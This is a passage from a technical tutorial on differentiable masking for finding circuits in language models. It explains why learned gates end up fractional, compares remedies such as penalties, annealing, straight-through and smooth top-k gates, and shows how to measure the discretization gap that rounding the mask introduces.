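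A small gate isn't necessarily unimportant. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* that only a gate of exactly zero is guaranteed to block an input completely, because any other value may leak some information.

Some circuits seem to need their output rescaled even when no gate is fractional. Gao and colleagues use gates of exactly zero or one in the forward pass, yet their final circuits are often badly calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they assign are too extreme or not extreme enough. Once the circuit's size is set, they fit a scale and a shift to its final logits (the raw scores behind the probabilities) with 16 optimizer steps. They say it's unclear whether this is principled in general. Unlike fractional gates, the correction is made in one visible place, at the output, and leaves the mask unambiguous.

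Soft gates are less of a problem when the aim is to score components rather than extract a circuit. Nam and colleagues multiplied each head's output by its gate and used the trained gate values to sort heads into those that help the task, interfere with it or are irrelevant to it. They then checked the scores by switching heads fully on and off in score order. Removing the helpful heads lowered the probability of the right answer, removing the irrelevant ones hardly changed it, and removing the interfering ones raised it. Individual scores still need caution because, as the two-gate example suggests, two heads that share a job can each get a low score.

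### Gates that stop moving

Gates can also be fractional because they are still moving toward zero or one. For a sigmoid gate, the gradient on the trainable parameter $\theta$ contains the factor $z(1-z)/\tau$, which shrinks as the gate approaches either end. At a temperature of 1, this factor is 0.25 when the gate is at 0.5, but only about 0.01 when the gate is at 0.01 or 0.99.

If the task doesn't use an edge, only the L1 penalty acts on its gate. With plain gradient descent and a small learning rate, the gate takes about seven times as many steps to fall from 0.1 to 0.01 as from 0.5 to 0.1. Falling from 0.01 to 0.001 takes almost ten times as many steps as falling from 0.1 to 0.01. Optimizers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each parameter, reduce this slowdown, but a run of a few thousand steps can still leave many gates partway to zero.

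Without a size penalty, a gate that doesn't affect the task gets no consistent gradient and stays roughly where it started, so its value is meaningless. To address this, Nam and colleagues apply their penalty to $\theta$, the inverse sigmoid of the gate, rather than to the gate's value. The penalty's slope is constant, so its push doesn't fade as the gate approaches zero or one. They clip the penalty to keep the task loss dominant.

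One test first fits the gates without a penalty, then continues the fit twice, once with a penalty that pushes gates towards one and once with a penalty that pushes them towards zero. In both continued fits, a helpful head stays near one and an interfering head stays near zero. An irrelevant head follows the penalty, ending at one in the first and near zero in the second. Counting heads with an irrelevance score of at least 0.5, 63.0% were irrelevant on a set of syntax tasks, 64.6% on commonsense questions and 39.0% on mathematics. So on two of the three tasks, a single fit without a penalty would have left most gate values without a clear interpretation.

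Starting values also matter. *SafeSeek* starts its gates very close to one to preserve the model's normal behaviour. This is sensible for the reasons given in the previous section, but it puts every gate where the sigmoid's gradient is weakest. At $\theta = 5$, a plain sigmoid gate has a value of 0.993, and its gradient is about 38 times smaller than when the gate's value is 0.5.

### How often a hard concrete gate is fractional

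Hard concrete gates can be exactly zero or one, but how often they are depends on $\theta$, which most papers write as $\log\alpha$. With the usual stretch, the probability that a draw is fractional is

$$P(0 < m < 1) = \sigma(\tau \log 11 - \theta) - \sigma(-\tau \log 11 - \theta).$$

At the common temperature of 2/3, $\tau \log 11$ is about 1.6, which gives these shares:

| $\theta$ | Exactly zero | Fractional | Exactly one | Gate without noise |
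|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 66% | 17% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 7% | 58% | 35% | 0.78 |
| 2 | 3% | 37% | 60% | 0.96 |
| 3 | 1% | 19% | 80% | 1 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 3% | 97% | 1 |

For negative $\theta$, the zero and one columns swap. Under the variant formula that Bhaskar and colleagues print, the fractional shares at $\theta$ = 3 and 5 would be about 29% and 2%.

Exact zeros and ones are therefore possible but not guaranteed. If all 32,491 edge gates in GPT-2 small were at 5 or −5, a single draw would still contain about 1,000 fractional gates. A final circuit with 3.4% of the edges has about 1,100 edges, so the relaxed model would have nearly as many blended edges as the circuit has in total. The set of blended edges would change with every draw.

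The last column can be misleading. The noise-free gate is exactly one once $\theta$ passes about 2.4, but at that point 29% of training draws are still fractional. A histogram of noise-free gates can therefore look perfectly binary even when the model was trained with many fractional gate values.

Gates whose draws are mostly clipped to zero or one also learn slowly, because a clipped draw passes no gradient, although Louizos and colleagues don't expect this to be a problem in practice. *ConSA* (2026) uses hard concrete gates to choose, for each head, between full attention and a local version that takes less compute. It starts every $\theta$ at 5 so that the model begins close to its original form. At a temperature of 2/3 and the usual stretch, such a gate would get a gradient from the task on only about 3% of draws.

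### Penalties on fractional values

A direct remedy is to penalize fractional gates. De Cao and colleagues did this in an early study that searched for neurons in an LSTM, an older type of language model. They wanted a small set of neurons that could switch the model's prediction from a singular to a plural verb or back. Besides limiting the number of selected neurons, they limited the expected number of gates strictly between zero and one:

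$$\sum_i P(0 < m_i < 1) \le \beta .$$

Each term in the sum is the probability from the table above. In the paper, $\beta$ is a number between zero and one, so the limit is presumably meant as a share of all gates. After training, a gate becomes one if its expected value is above 0.5 and zero otherwise.

The method needed about 5 of the 1,300 hidden units and switched the verb in 88.8% of cases. De Cao and colleagues report no run without the constraint, so we can't tell how much it contributed. Their appendix also describes a modified hard concrete gate that can be exactly zero but never exactly one. With that gate, every nonzero draw counts as fractional, so the constraint would only repeat the limit on size. The original gate is the better choice for use with the constraint because it can also be exactly one.

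A simpler penalty adds $m\,z(1-z)$ to the loss for each gate, where $m$ now stands for the weight of the penalty. The term is zero at both ends and largest at 0.5. In the one-gate example the loss becomes

$$L(z) = (1-z)^2 + cz + m\,z(1-z).$$

At $z = 1$ the slope is $c - m$, so the gate reaches one if $m$ is at least $c$. For $c = 0.4$, a weight of $m = 0.2$ only moves the optimum from 0.8 to 0.875, while $m = 0.4$ moves it to 1. At $z = 0$ the slope is $m + c - 2$. With $c$ still at 0.4, this slope is positive when $m$ is above 1.6, and any gate close enough to zero then falls to zero and stays there. With $m = 2$, this happens to a gate that starts below 0.2, even though the task needs it. As $m$ grows further, the tipping point approaches 0.5, and the penalty just rounds each gate to zero or one, whichever is closer to its starting value.

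The safe range is narrower for less important edges. Give the matching term a weight $w$, so that keeping the edge is worthwhile if $w$ is above $c$. The gate then reaches one from any starting value if $m$ lies between $c$ and $2w - c$. For $w = 0.5$ and $c = 0.4$ that is only from 0.4 to 0.6. At $m = c$ the loss simplifies to

$$L(z) = c + (w - c)(1-z)^2 ,$$

which sends the gate towards one when $w$ is above $c$ and towards zero when it is below. (A useless gate that starts at exactly one would stay there, because the slope at that point is zero.) Real losses aren't this simple, but the example suggests starting with a weight close to the size penalty and not far above it.

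With two interchangeable gates, the penalty makes any difference between them grow. At $c = 0.4$ and $m = 0.5$, a start at $(0.9, 0.4)$ now ends at $(1, 0)$, which is the right circuit. A start at $(1, 1)$ still ends in a tie, with both gates at about 0.37, so rounding deletes both as before. Slight random noise in the starting values would break the tie, but which gate survives would then be random.

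Srinivas, Subramanya and Babu introduced this term to neural network pruning in *Training Sparse Neural Networks* (2016), crediting earlier work by Murray and Ng on optimization with binary variables. They interpret $z(1-z)$ as the variance of a random switch that is open with probability $z$. In the one-gate example, a random switch has an expected matching loss of $1 - z$, which equals $(1-z)^2 + z(1-z)$, so using a random switch has the same effect as adding the penalty with $m = 1$. The noise in hard concrete gates creates some of the same pressure, because a gate that varies from draw to draw raises the expected loss.

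Their measurements on one layer of a small digit classifier fit this interpretation. When they sampled the gates at random, the variance of the resulting sparsity was 16.1% with neither penalty and 5.4% with the $z(1-z)$ term alone. The term can't replace a size penalty, though, because it did little to make the network smaller. With thresholded gates, sparsity was 54.5% without penalties, 62.1% with the $z(1-z)$ term and 99.0% with the size term.

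Jeong and Kwak tested the term more directly in *Learning Dynamic BERT via Trainable Gate Variables and a Bi-modal Regularizer* (2021). They trained gates that remove input tokens at each layer of BERT, an older language model. Histograms show that the gates gathered near zero and one with the term but not without it. Accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, was 82.4% with the term and 60.9% without it. Scores on two other tasks were 15 to 22 points lower without the term.

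This is good evidence that the term separates gates, but weaker evidence about circuits. Jeong and Kwak trained BERT's weights together with the gates, so the model could adapt to whatever the mask removed, which a frozen model can't do. Their comparison also omits how many tokens each version kept. They gave the term a weight of 2.0, compared with 0.01 for the size term, and started the gates at random values between zero and one. If the one-gate example generalizes, a weight that strong could make the starting values determine the final values of many gates.

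Both penalties have zero slope at the midpoint between zero and one, so neither moves a gate whose value is exactly there. They also act only on the gates' values and don't change what the model computes with them. Other remedies change the gates themselves, either by lowering the temperature during training or by using zero-or-one gates in the forward pass.

### Checking a trained mask

The most informative check is a histogram of all the gates at the end of training. A well-separated mask has a tall peak at zero, a smaller peak at one and little in between. For hard concrete gates, a plot of $\theta$ is also useful, because the noise-free values don't distinguish $\theta = 2.5$ from $\theta = 5$. In Edge Pruning, the histogram should show the product of each edge gate and its node gate. If both gates are at 0.7, each passes a threshold of 0.5, but the edge carries only 49% of the clean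 signal.

The share of ambiguous gates (those between 0.1 and 0.9) and the mean of $z(1-z)$ make runs easier to compare. But when most gates are near zero, both are small even if many of the circuit's edges are ambiguous. In GPT-2 small, 300 ambiguous edges are less than 1% of the graph but more than a quarter of a circuit with 1,100 edges. It is better to report the number of ambiguous gates next to the number of edges in the circuit.

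The mean of $z(1-z)$ needs a similar correction. *LaPrune* (2026), a method for very large masks, controls how binary a mask is by fixing the mean and the mean square of its values. Its hardness parameter can be rearranged into

$$\gamma = 1 - \frac{\text{mean of } z(1-z)}{d\,(1-d)},$$

where $d$ is the average gate. This is 0 if every gate has the same value and 1 if every gate is exactly zero or one. Suppose the average gate is 0.034 and the mean of $z(1-z)$ is 0.03. That seems low next to the maximum of 0.25, but $\gamma$ is only about 0.09, so the mask has hardly separated at all.

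Even a high $\gamma$ doesn't guarantee that gates reach exactly zero. At the same average and $\gamma = 0.9$, every gate that looks shut could be at 0.0034. Across about 31,500 edges, these values would add up to the weight of 107 open gates. Counting exact zeros would reveal this.

The effect of ambiguous gates also depends on the rounding rule, which varies between papers. De Cao and colleagues keep a gate if its expected value is above 0.5, which for a standard hard concrete gate means that $\theta$ is above zero. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* keeps a gate if $\theta$ is above $\tau \log(-l/r)$, where $l$ and $r$ are the ends of the stretched interval. With the usual settings this threshold is about −1.6, where a gate is nonzero in half of all draws. A gate at $\theta = -1$ is therefore part of the circuit under the second rule but not the first. The choice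 of rule hardly matters if few gates lie between −1.6 and 0.

When many gates are fractional, the small examples suggest ways to find the cause. Lowering the size penalty and continuing training should move a gate towards one if the penalty was holding it down. In the one-gate case, halving $c$ halves the distance from one. A gate that stays fractional with no size penalty is either scaling its component's output to a useful level or getting no gradient from the task. Changing the gate's value by hand tells these apart, because the loss will change only in the first case. To test for redundancy, one can fix a gate at one and resume training to see whether others fall. If the gates are still drifting when training ends, the run was probably too short.

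## Pushing gates to zero or one during training

Temperature annealing makes a smooth gate steeper during training, until almost any parameter value puts the gate near zero or one. A straight-through gate is instead exactly zero or one in the forward pass from the start.

### Temperature annealing

Write the gate as

$$z = \sigma(b\,\theta),$$

where $b$ is one over the temperature. Savarese, Silva and Maire (2020) introduced this scheme as continuous sparsification in *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification*. They used it to find sparse subnetworks in image classifiers, and raised $b$ exponentially from 1 to 200 during training. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) applied it to frozen transformers in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, where the mask selects the weights that compute a hypothesized intermediate quantity.

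The gradient on $\theta$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the gate, multiplied by a factor of $b\,z(1-z)$. For a gate at $\theta = 0.05$, just on the open side, the factor changes like this:

| $b$ | Gate | Gradient factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 2.4 |
| 31 | 0.82 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 0.993 | 0.66 |
| 200 | 0.99995 | 0.009 |

The gate thus goes from partly open to fully open without any change in $\theta$. The gradient factor grows about 18-fold and then falls almost to zero. It peaks when $b$ is about $1.54/|\theta|$, so gates settle later the closer their parameters are to zero. On the exponential schedule, the peak comes about a fifth of the way through training for a gate at $\theta = 0.5$ and about two thirds of the way through for a gate at $\theta = 0.05$.

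If $b$ rises too fast, gates freeze wherever they are. Suppose that random starting noise puts a useful gate at $\theta = -0.1$ and that the loss pulls it upwards with constant force. Under plain gradient descent with small steps, the gate needs about 30,000 times as many steps to reach zero at $b = 200$ as at $b = 1$. Starting from $-0.05$, it needs less than three times as many. A small difference in starting noise can therefore determine whether a gate recovers. Adam reduces this problem by dividing each step by the recent size of the gradient, but only while the gradient stays well above the small constant $\epsilon$ in the denominator.

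If $b$ rises slowly, the gates may not harden at all, because the temperature doesn't affect which gate value minimizes the loss. For example, the one-gate loss $(1-z)^2 + 0.4z$ is lowest at $z = 0.8$ at every temperature. The gate stays at 0.8 if $\theta$ shrinks from 1.39 at $b = 1$ to 0.007 at $b = 200$. Plain gradient descent can shrink $\theta$ this way if the learning rate is below about 0.001 by the end, and training then finishes with the gate still at 0.8.

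A larger learning rate does push gates to zero or one, but it can push them to the wrong value. At $b = 100$ with a learning rate of 0.1, a gate at 0.9 is slightly above its optimum, and a single step moves $\theta$ from 0.02 to −0.16, which shuts the gate almost completely. Its gradient is then so weak that the gate practically never reopens, although the task needs it. The gate hardens because the optimizer overshoots the optimum, not because closing the gate lowers the loss. It therefore makes sense to lower the learning rate as $b$ rises, and to combine annealing with a penalty on fractional values if the optimum is fractional.

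Annealing helps separate nearly tied gates, but exactly equal gates stay tied. If two interchangeable gates differ by 0.01 in $\theta$, their values are almost the same at $b = 1$, but at $b = 200$ they can be 0.73 and 0.27.

Lowering the temperature of a hard concrete gate brings the relaxed model closer to a real circuit but has a different drawback, a noisier gradient. At $\theta = 3$, a temperature of 0.1 cuts the share of fractional draws from 19% to 2%. Only fractional draws pass a gradient to $\theta$, so 98% of the draws provide no gradient from the task loss, and the rest provide a much larger one.

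There is little direct evidence about annealing in circuit search. Arora and colleagues tested a sigmoid mask as a baseline, annealing its temperature from 50 to 0.1. It did worse than their own method, with an average area under the faithfulness curve of 1.48 against 2.06, but the two methods also differ in how they control circuit size. The annealed masks were consistent across size penalties, and on average 97% of the components in a smaller circuit were also in the larger one. Chance events early in training therefore don't seem to make results erratic at the level of whole heads and MLPs, although runs with the same starting values and data order would share those events.

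### Zero-or-one gates in the forward pass

*SafeSeek* avoids a mismatch between training and testing by applying the threshold during training. Its gate is

$$m = \sigma(\theta), \qquad \hat{m} = \mathbb{1}(m > 0.5), \qquad \frac{\partial \hat{m}}{\partial m} := 1 .$$

The model runs with $\hat{m}$, and the last equation makes the program ignore the threshold when it computes gradients, leaving the derivative of a sigmoid. Gao and colleagues also use this derivative in place of their step function's, but they keep the parameters near the threshold, where this substitute gradient is strong, while *SafeSeek* starts them far above it.

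In both methods, the model at each training step is an actual circuit, so the matching loss needs no correction for rounding. DiscoGP, the method of Yu and colleagues, also runs the model with zero-or-one gates, but it adds random noise to each gate's parameter before applying the threshold. This avoids blending clean and replacement activations, but the random circuits used in training still differ from the single circuit that the researcher keeps. If every edge gate's parameter in GPT-2 small were 5 or −5, a random draw would still set about 220 of the 32,491 edges differently from the final circuit, which would contain perhaps 1,100 edges.

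DiscoGP's size term equals the expected density of the circuit in the forward pass, but *SafeSeek* penalizes the smooth value $m$. Gates with $m = 0.51$ and $m = 0.99$ are equally open in the forward pass, but the second is penalized almost twice as much. The penalty therefore keeps pushing open gates towards the threshold even when this doesn't change the circuit.

### What the biased gradient does

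The update to a gate that can only be open or shut should depend on the difference in loss between those two states. The straight-through gradient instead uses the slope of the loss at the gate's current state.

For the loss $(1-z)^2 + 0.4z$, opening the gate lowers the loss from 1 to 0.4, so the gate should stay open. But the slope is +0.4 at one, which pushes the gate shut, and −1.6 at zero, which pushes it open. An open gate drifts down to the threshold in small steps, closes, and jumps back with a step four times as large. It is therefore open in four out of five steps, which matches the value of 0.8 at which the smooth gate settled. Because the hard gate keeps switching, the final circuit depends on when training stops. With 50 such edges flipping independently, about ten would be missing at any moment.

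Two interchangeable gates can flip together if their parameters are equal, because both get the same gradient. For example, if the loss for gates $x$ and $y$ is $(1-x-y)^2 + 0.4(x+y)$, the best circuit has one gate open, at a loss of 0.4. But the slope for each gate is +2.4 when both are open, which pushes them shut, and −1.6 when both are shut, which pushes them open. They are open 40% of the time, and the loss alternates between 1.8 and 1 without reaching 0.4.

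A small difference between the parameters of two interchangeable gates breaks the tie only if it is larger than one upward step, so that one gate crosses the threshold while the other stays shut. A falling learning rate shrinks the steps, so it can break near ties late in training, but it doesn't stop a single gate from hovering around the threshold. For that problem, it is better to record how often each gate was open over the last few hundred steps. A gate open 80% of the time probably belongs in the circuit, but two interchangeable gates would each be open 40% of the time, and rounding would delete both.

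Yu and colleagues report the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy for every method they compare. This is sensible when gates flip, because it selects a checkpoint where the circuit works, but it hides how unstable training was. A plot of how many gates change state per step would show this instability.

DiscoGP's noise also helps with ties. If the two gates are open independently with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the expected loss is

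$$(1-p)(1-q) + pq + 0.4\,(p+q),$$

and its slope for $p$ is $2q - 0.6$. When $q$ is below 0.3, $p$ rises, and when $q$ is above 0.3, $p$ falls. The tied state is therefore unstable, and random draws will eventually push one gate open and the other shut. Which gate wins is a matter of chance.

In DiscoGP, the temperature changes only the gradient. It doesn't affect whether a gate is open, because $s$ exceeds 0.5 whenever the parameter plus noise is above zero. At a temperature of 1 in the one-gate example, a gate that is almost always open gets only 39% of the upward pull it should get from the task. A size penalty above 0.39 then keeps the gate from becoming reliably open, even though the edge is worth keeping up to a penalty of 1.

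As the temperature falls, the pull approaches its correct value. The gradient then comes mainly from draws close to the threshold, which are open and shut about equally often, so the slopes of the loss at zero and one get equal weight. For a quadratic loss, the average of those two slopes is exactly the difference in loss between an open and a shut gate. However, few draws land near the threshold, so each gate receives large gradients, but rarely. Yu and colleagues report neither a temperature nor a schedule, so it is hard to tell where on this scale their results lie.

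DiscoGP still works well. With gates only on edges, it found an IOI circuit with 2.97% of the edges and 100% test accuracy, even with everything else set to zero. On a test of grammatical agreement, a circuit with 2.87% of the edges reached 95.5% accuracy. A biased gradient can therefore lead to good circuits, but Yu and colleagues didn't train the same masks with smooth gates, so these results don't show that hard gates were the reason.

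### Smooth top-k gates

Arora and colleagues made that comparison. Their gate, $z_i = \sigma(S_i + c_k)$, is smooth in both passes, and the shift $c_k$ that holds the gates to the budget $k$ also changes how they learn. If $g_i$ is the slope of the loss with respect to gate $i$, the gradient on its score is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial S_i} = z_i(1-z_i)\,(g_i - \bar{g}), \qquad \bar{g} = \frac{\sum_j z_j(1-z_j)\,g_j}{\sum_j z_j(1-z_j)} .$$

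A component's score therefore rises only if opening its gate helps more than average. Gates near the current cut-off change the most. The sum of all scores stays constant under plain gradient descent. When Arora and colleagues blocked the gradient through the shift, which removes $\bar{g}$ from the formula, the average area score fell from 2.06 to 1.39.

Their ablations cover the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark's twelve combinations of task and model. Every variant is scored with hard masks, even if it was trained with smooth gates, so fractional solutions that stop working after rounding don't score well. The main variants keep exactly the top $k$ components open in the forward pass. In the backward pass, they use either the gradient of the smooth top-k gate or an identity gradient, which passes each gate's gradient unchanged to its score. The table gives validation scores with budgets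 drawn uniformly. A random order of components scores about 0.25.

| Forward pass | Gradient | Optimizer | IOI on Qwen (nodes) | Average, nodes | Average, edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Smooth | Adam | 1.57 | 2.06 | 6.59 |
| Hard | Smooth | Adam | 1.55 | 1.96 | 6.88 |
| Smooth | Smooth | SGD | 1.56 | 2.00 | 6.36 |
| Hard | Identity | SGD | 0.25 | 1.70 | 6.73 |

For circuits made of whole heads and MLPs, gates that were smooth in both the forward and backward passes did best. They scored only 0.10 higher than gates with a hard forward pass and a smooth gradient, with one run per variant. The smooth version's average test score had a standard deviation of 0.04 across three seeds, so the difference is probably real but small. A variant that took its gradient from a hard concrete gate scored 0.58. This is consistent with clipped gates getting no gradient, though the ablation doesn't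 test that explanation.

The identity gradient failed completely on IOI with Qwen2.5-0.5B, scoring 0.25, which is also what a circuit gets if it fails at every tested size up to half the model. One essential component ranked near the bottom would be enough to cause this. Arora and colleagues call the ordering pathological and the problem specific to this task, but their table has the same score for subtraction on Llama 3.1 8B.

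Their derivation suggests a cause. With an identity gradient, each update equals the change in a component's activation times the slope of the loss, measured in the current circuit. Edge attribution patching uses the same estimate, but only once, on the full model, and it also scores 0.25 on the Qwen task. Averaging the slope over five points between the corrupted and clean prompts doesn't help, but averaging over ten raises the score to 1.37, and using one random point per example raises it to 1.36. The slope at the end point seems to be misleading on this task, and slopes from points in between correct it.

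Smooth top-k gates collect such slopes automatically. All scores start at zero, so every gate initially equals $k/n$, and random budgets vary this value from zero to one. Arora and colleagues prove that the expected first step of plain gradient descent is a weighted average of slopes along this path, with most weight in the middle.

Still, the failure looks more like instability than a fixed flaw in one gradient. With budgets drawn log-uniformly, which favours small circuits, the identity gradient scored 1.52 on the Qwen task, while the hard forward pass with a smooth gradient, which had worked before, fell to 0.25. Adding noise to the forward pass fixed the identity version on Qwen, where it scored 1.45, but lowered its average over all tasks from 1.70 to 1.46.

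### The case for hard forward passes

On edges the result is reversed, and hard forward passes do better under both optimizers. With Adam, two tasks on Gemma 2 2B account for almost nine tenths of the margin. On IOI with GPT-2 small, smooth gates were slightly ahead, at 10.59 against 10.30. For individual MLP neurons in Llama, the two versions are practically tied, averaging 4.73 for smooth gates and 4.70 for hard ones across the eight tasks. With attention heads added, hard gates lead by 5.04 to 4.64.

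These comparisons don't support a general rule that smooth gates are better. A plausible reason for the difference is that edge masks have far more gates, so small blends add up to a larger departure from any real circuit. But the ablations weren't designed to test this, and the node masks were trained on 500 examples while the edge masks were trained on 5,000.

The training objective also matters. Arora and colleagues maximize the logit difference between the right and wrong answers. If the aim is instead to match the full model's probabilities, fractional gates could do more harm, because the match may depend on scaling components rather than fully keeping or removing them. The ablations also evaluate a whole ranking of components. A researcher who wants one circuit of fixed size has more reason to train on that circuit directly.

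Smooth top-k gates also need some tuning when there are many of them. Masks over individual neurons did worse when trained using Adam with its default $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$ than when trained using plain gradient descent. A tiny $\epsilon$ makes Adam's first step depend only on the sign of each gradient, so the gate for a neuron with a large effect moves no further than the gate for one with a negligible effect. Raising $\epsilon$ to $10^{-2}$ solved this.

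### Sampling the effect of a gate

If a gate is open with probability $p$, the slope of the expected loss in $p$ is exactly $L(1) - L(0)$, where $L(1)$ and $L(0)$ are the expected losses with the gate open and shut. Measuring this directly would take two runs of the model for each gate. The REINFORCE estimator avoids the extra runs by drawing random zero-or-one masks and raising the probability of the gate settings that came with a low loss. It is unbiased, but the estimates are very noisy because each gate's update uses a loss that also depends on thousands of other gates.

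Li and Janson (2024) found a compromise, uniform gradient sampling, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Each edge has a trainable probability of being in the circuit. In each run, the program sets some gates to zero or one at random and draws the others uniformly between zero and one. The uniform gates supply the gradient, because the slope at a uniformly random point has the right average:

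$$\int_0^1 L'(z)\,dz = L(1) - L(0).$$

In the one-gate example, the slope rises evenly from −1.6 at zero to 0.4 at one. Its average is −0.6, which correctly pushes the gate open. The straight-through gate receives only the slopes at zero and one, and it flips between those two values.

The average is exact if one gate varies while the rest are zero or one. When several gates are fractional in the same run, each slope partly describes a blended model, so some of the earlier mismatch returns. The method also needs many samples. Arora and colleagues list about 7,000 to 114,000 training sequences for it, compared with 5,000 for their own edge masks.

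They include published results for three of the twelve combinations, on which uniform gradient sampling has area scores of 0.96, 0.98 and 1.08. A faithful circuit should score about 1, and smooth top-k gates score much higher, from 4 to 10. On compactness, the second measure that Arora and colleagues added, uniform gradient sampling scores 0.86, 0.99 and 0.95, while smooth top-k gates trained with Adam and uniform budgets score 0.74, 0.96 and 0.96. Uniform gradient sampling may well be the better method for finding circuits that behave like the model, although three results are limited evidence.

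### Choosing a remedy

If most gates are close to zero or one but a few hundred are still drifting when training ends, the simplest remedy is to anneal late in the run, raising $b$ only after the gates have had time to separate. Raising it earlier would freeze the starting noise. If gates keep the same fractional values as $b$ rises, more annealing is unlikely to help because the loss itself favours those values, and the size penalty or the gate has to change.

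Hard gates in the forward pass are the remedy when a relaxed model works well but fails after rounding, particularly when the mask covers edges. With noise-free hard gates, as in *SafeSeek* or Gao and colleagues' method, the training loss is the loss of the actual circuit. If this loss jumps from step to step and the same gates keep flipping, random gates like DiscoGP's are worth trying, especially when components duplicate each other.

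The evidence best supports smooth top-k gates for ranking whole heads and MLPs, or for finding circuits of many sizes in one run. If the learned ranking does no better than a random ordering on one task but works on others, the slopes at zero and one may be misleading. In that case, smooth gates or uniform gradient sampling are better than an identity gradient, because both also use slopes between zero and one.

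## Rounding the mask and measuring what is lost

Most masks still need rounding after training, and the discretization gap measures how much this changes the loss. Write $m$ for the trained mask, $\hat{m}$ for the rounded one and $L$ for the matching loss. The gap is

$$\Delta = L(\hat{m}) - L(m),$$

with both losses computed on the same prompts and with the same ablation.

Rounding usually raises the matching term, but it can lower it. In the one-gate example with the loss $(1-z)^2 + 0.4z$, the size penalty pulls the gate below one and it settles at 0.8, where the matching term is 0.04. Rounding the gate up to one reduces that term to zero, so the gap is −0.04. If the edge instead carries 1.25 times the required signal, a gate at 0.8 passes exactly the required amount, and rounding raises the matching term from 0 to 0.0625.

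The sign of the gap also depends on which loss we measure. With the size term included, rounding raises the loss in the first example from 0.36 to 0.40, so the gap is positive. Rounding can't improve on a mask that is the global minimum of the measured loss, because every circuit is also a possible setting of the relaxed model. A negative gap therefore means that training minimized a different loss or didn't reach the global minimum.

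### Three sources of a bad circuit

A small gap doesn't show that the circuit is good. Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, makes this point about networks in which each neuron learns which Boolean function of its two inputs to compute, such as AND or OR. During training, a neuron outputs a weighted mixture of the candidate functions. Afterwards it keeps only the function with the largest weight. Gerlach splits the distance between the rounded network and the best possible discrete network into three parts:

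- The training gap is the loss of the trained relaxed network minus that of the best relaxed network. It is never negative.
- The relaxation gap is the loss of the best relaxed network minus that of the best discrete one. It is never positive, because the relaxed networks include all the discrete ones.
- The discretization gap is the loss of the rounded network minus that of the trained relaxed network.

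Applying this to circuit masks is an analogy. The algebra carries over, since a mask is also a discrete choice that training relaxes, but Gerlach's experiments are about a different kind of network. The loss also has to include the size term here, because otherwise the best circuit is simply the full model. For GPT-2 nobody knows the best circuit, so only the discretization gap is measurable. In the two-gate examples from earlier, with a penalty of 0.4 per gate and a threshold of 0.5, we can calculate all three:

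| Example | Training gap | Relaxation gap | Discretization gap | Distance from best circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable gates, ending at 0.4 and 0.4 | 0 | −0.04 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Interchangeable gates, ending at 0.65 and 0.15 | 0 | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Chain of two gates, both collapsed to zero | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.20 |

The collapsed chain has no discretization gap because there is nothing left to round, but its circuit is useless. The second row has a positive gap and the best possible circuit.

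De Cao and colleagues searched for neurons that control verb number, comparing hard concrete gates with REINFORCE, whose masks have no fractional values to round. Over 25 runs, hard concrete gates averaged 92.3% accuracy with 4.3 neurons and took half an hour, while REINFORCE averaged 87.6% with 6.0 neurons and took 3.6 hours. REINFORCE's noisy gradient probably hurt its results more than rounding hurt those of the hard concrete gates.

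The best figures on shrinking the gap also come from logic gate networks. In *Mind the Gap*, Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) added Gumbel noise and a straight-through estimator, which DiscoGP's gate also uses, and report a 98% smaller gap. But this addresses only one of the three terms.

Even when every gate is close to 0 or 1, rounding can produce a bad circuit. Gerlach proves this with a construction that resembles the interchangeable gates. Suppose a task can be done perfectly with the signal from any 10 of 1,000 identical edges. A relaxed model with every gate at 0.01 passes on exactly the right total, so it is globally optimal, but a threshold of 0.5 then deletes all 1,000 edges. With more edges, each gate is even closer to zero and rounding still deletes them all. The hardness measure $\gamma$ is zero here and would reveal the problem, whereas a histogram of the gates looks flawless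 and the mean of $z(1-z)$ is close to zero.

### Random gates in training, fixed gates afterwards

Hard concrete gates give three losses: the average loss over random draws of the gates, which training minimizes; the loss of the relaxed model without noise; and the loss of the binarized circuit. The gap is the binarized circuit's loss minus one of the other two, and its size depends on which one we subtract. It is best to subtract the noise-free loss and report the average over draws separately, so that the gap doesn't mix the effect of noise with the effect of rounding.

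The noise matters even if no gate is fractional, as in the DiscoGP method of Yu and colleagues. If a single necessary edge has a gate that is open in 90% of draws, the average matching loss is 0.1. The final circuit keeps the edge and has a loss of zero, so the training curve overstates the circuit's loss.

Sampling the mask during training can make the circuit look better than it is after rounding. Suppose ten edges carry the same signal, one of them is enough, and extra copies do no harm. If each edge is independently open in 30% of draws, at least one is open in 97% of them, so the training loss is low. Rounding with a threshold of 0.5 deletes all ten edges, so the final circuit loses the signal.

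Random draws from a large mask almost never match the final circuit exactly. This may be good for the circuit, since training selects edges that still work when a few others are missing. But it also means that measuring the training loss can't replace testing the circuit itself.

### Where to cut

The common rounding rules all rank the gates by trained value and keep the top of the ranking. They differ only in where they cut it. Take ten gates with the values

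$$0.95,\; 0.9,\; 0.6,\; 0.45,\; 0.4,\; 0.35,\; 0.2,\; 0.1,\; 0.05,\; 0 .$$

A fixed threshold of 0.5 keeps three of the ten gates. Bhaskar and colleagues mention 0.5 as an example, but in their experiments they choose the threshold so that the fraction of gates kept matches the mask's average value. The ten gates here add up to 4.0, so their average is 0.4 and the circuit should keep four. A binary search finds a threshold that does this, and any value between 0.4 and 0.45 works here. The thresholds in their experiments usually fell between 0.2 and 0.8.

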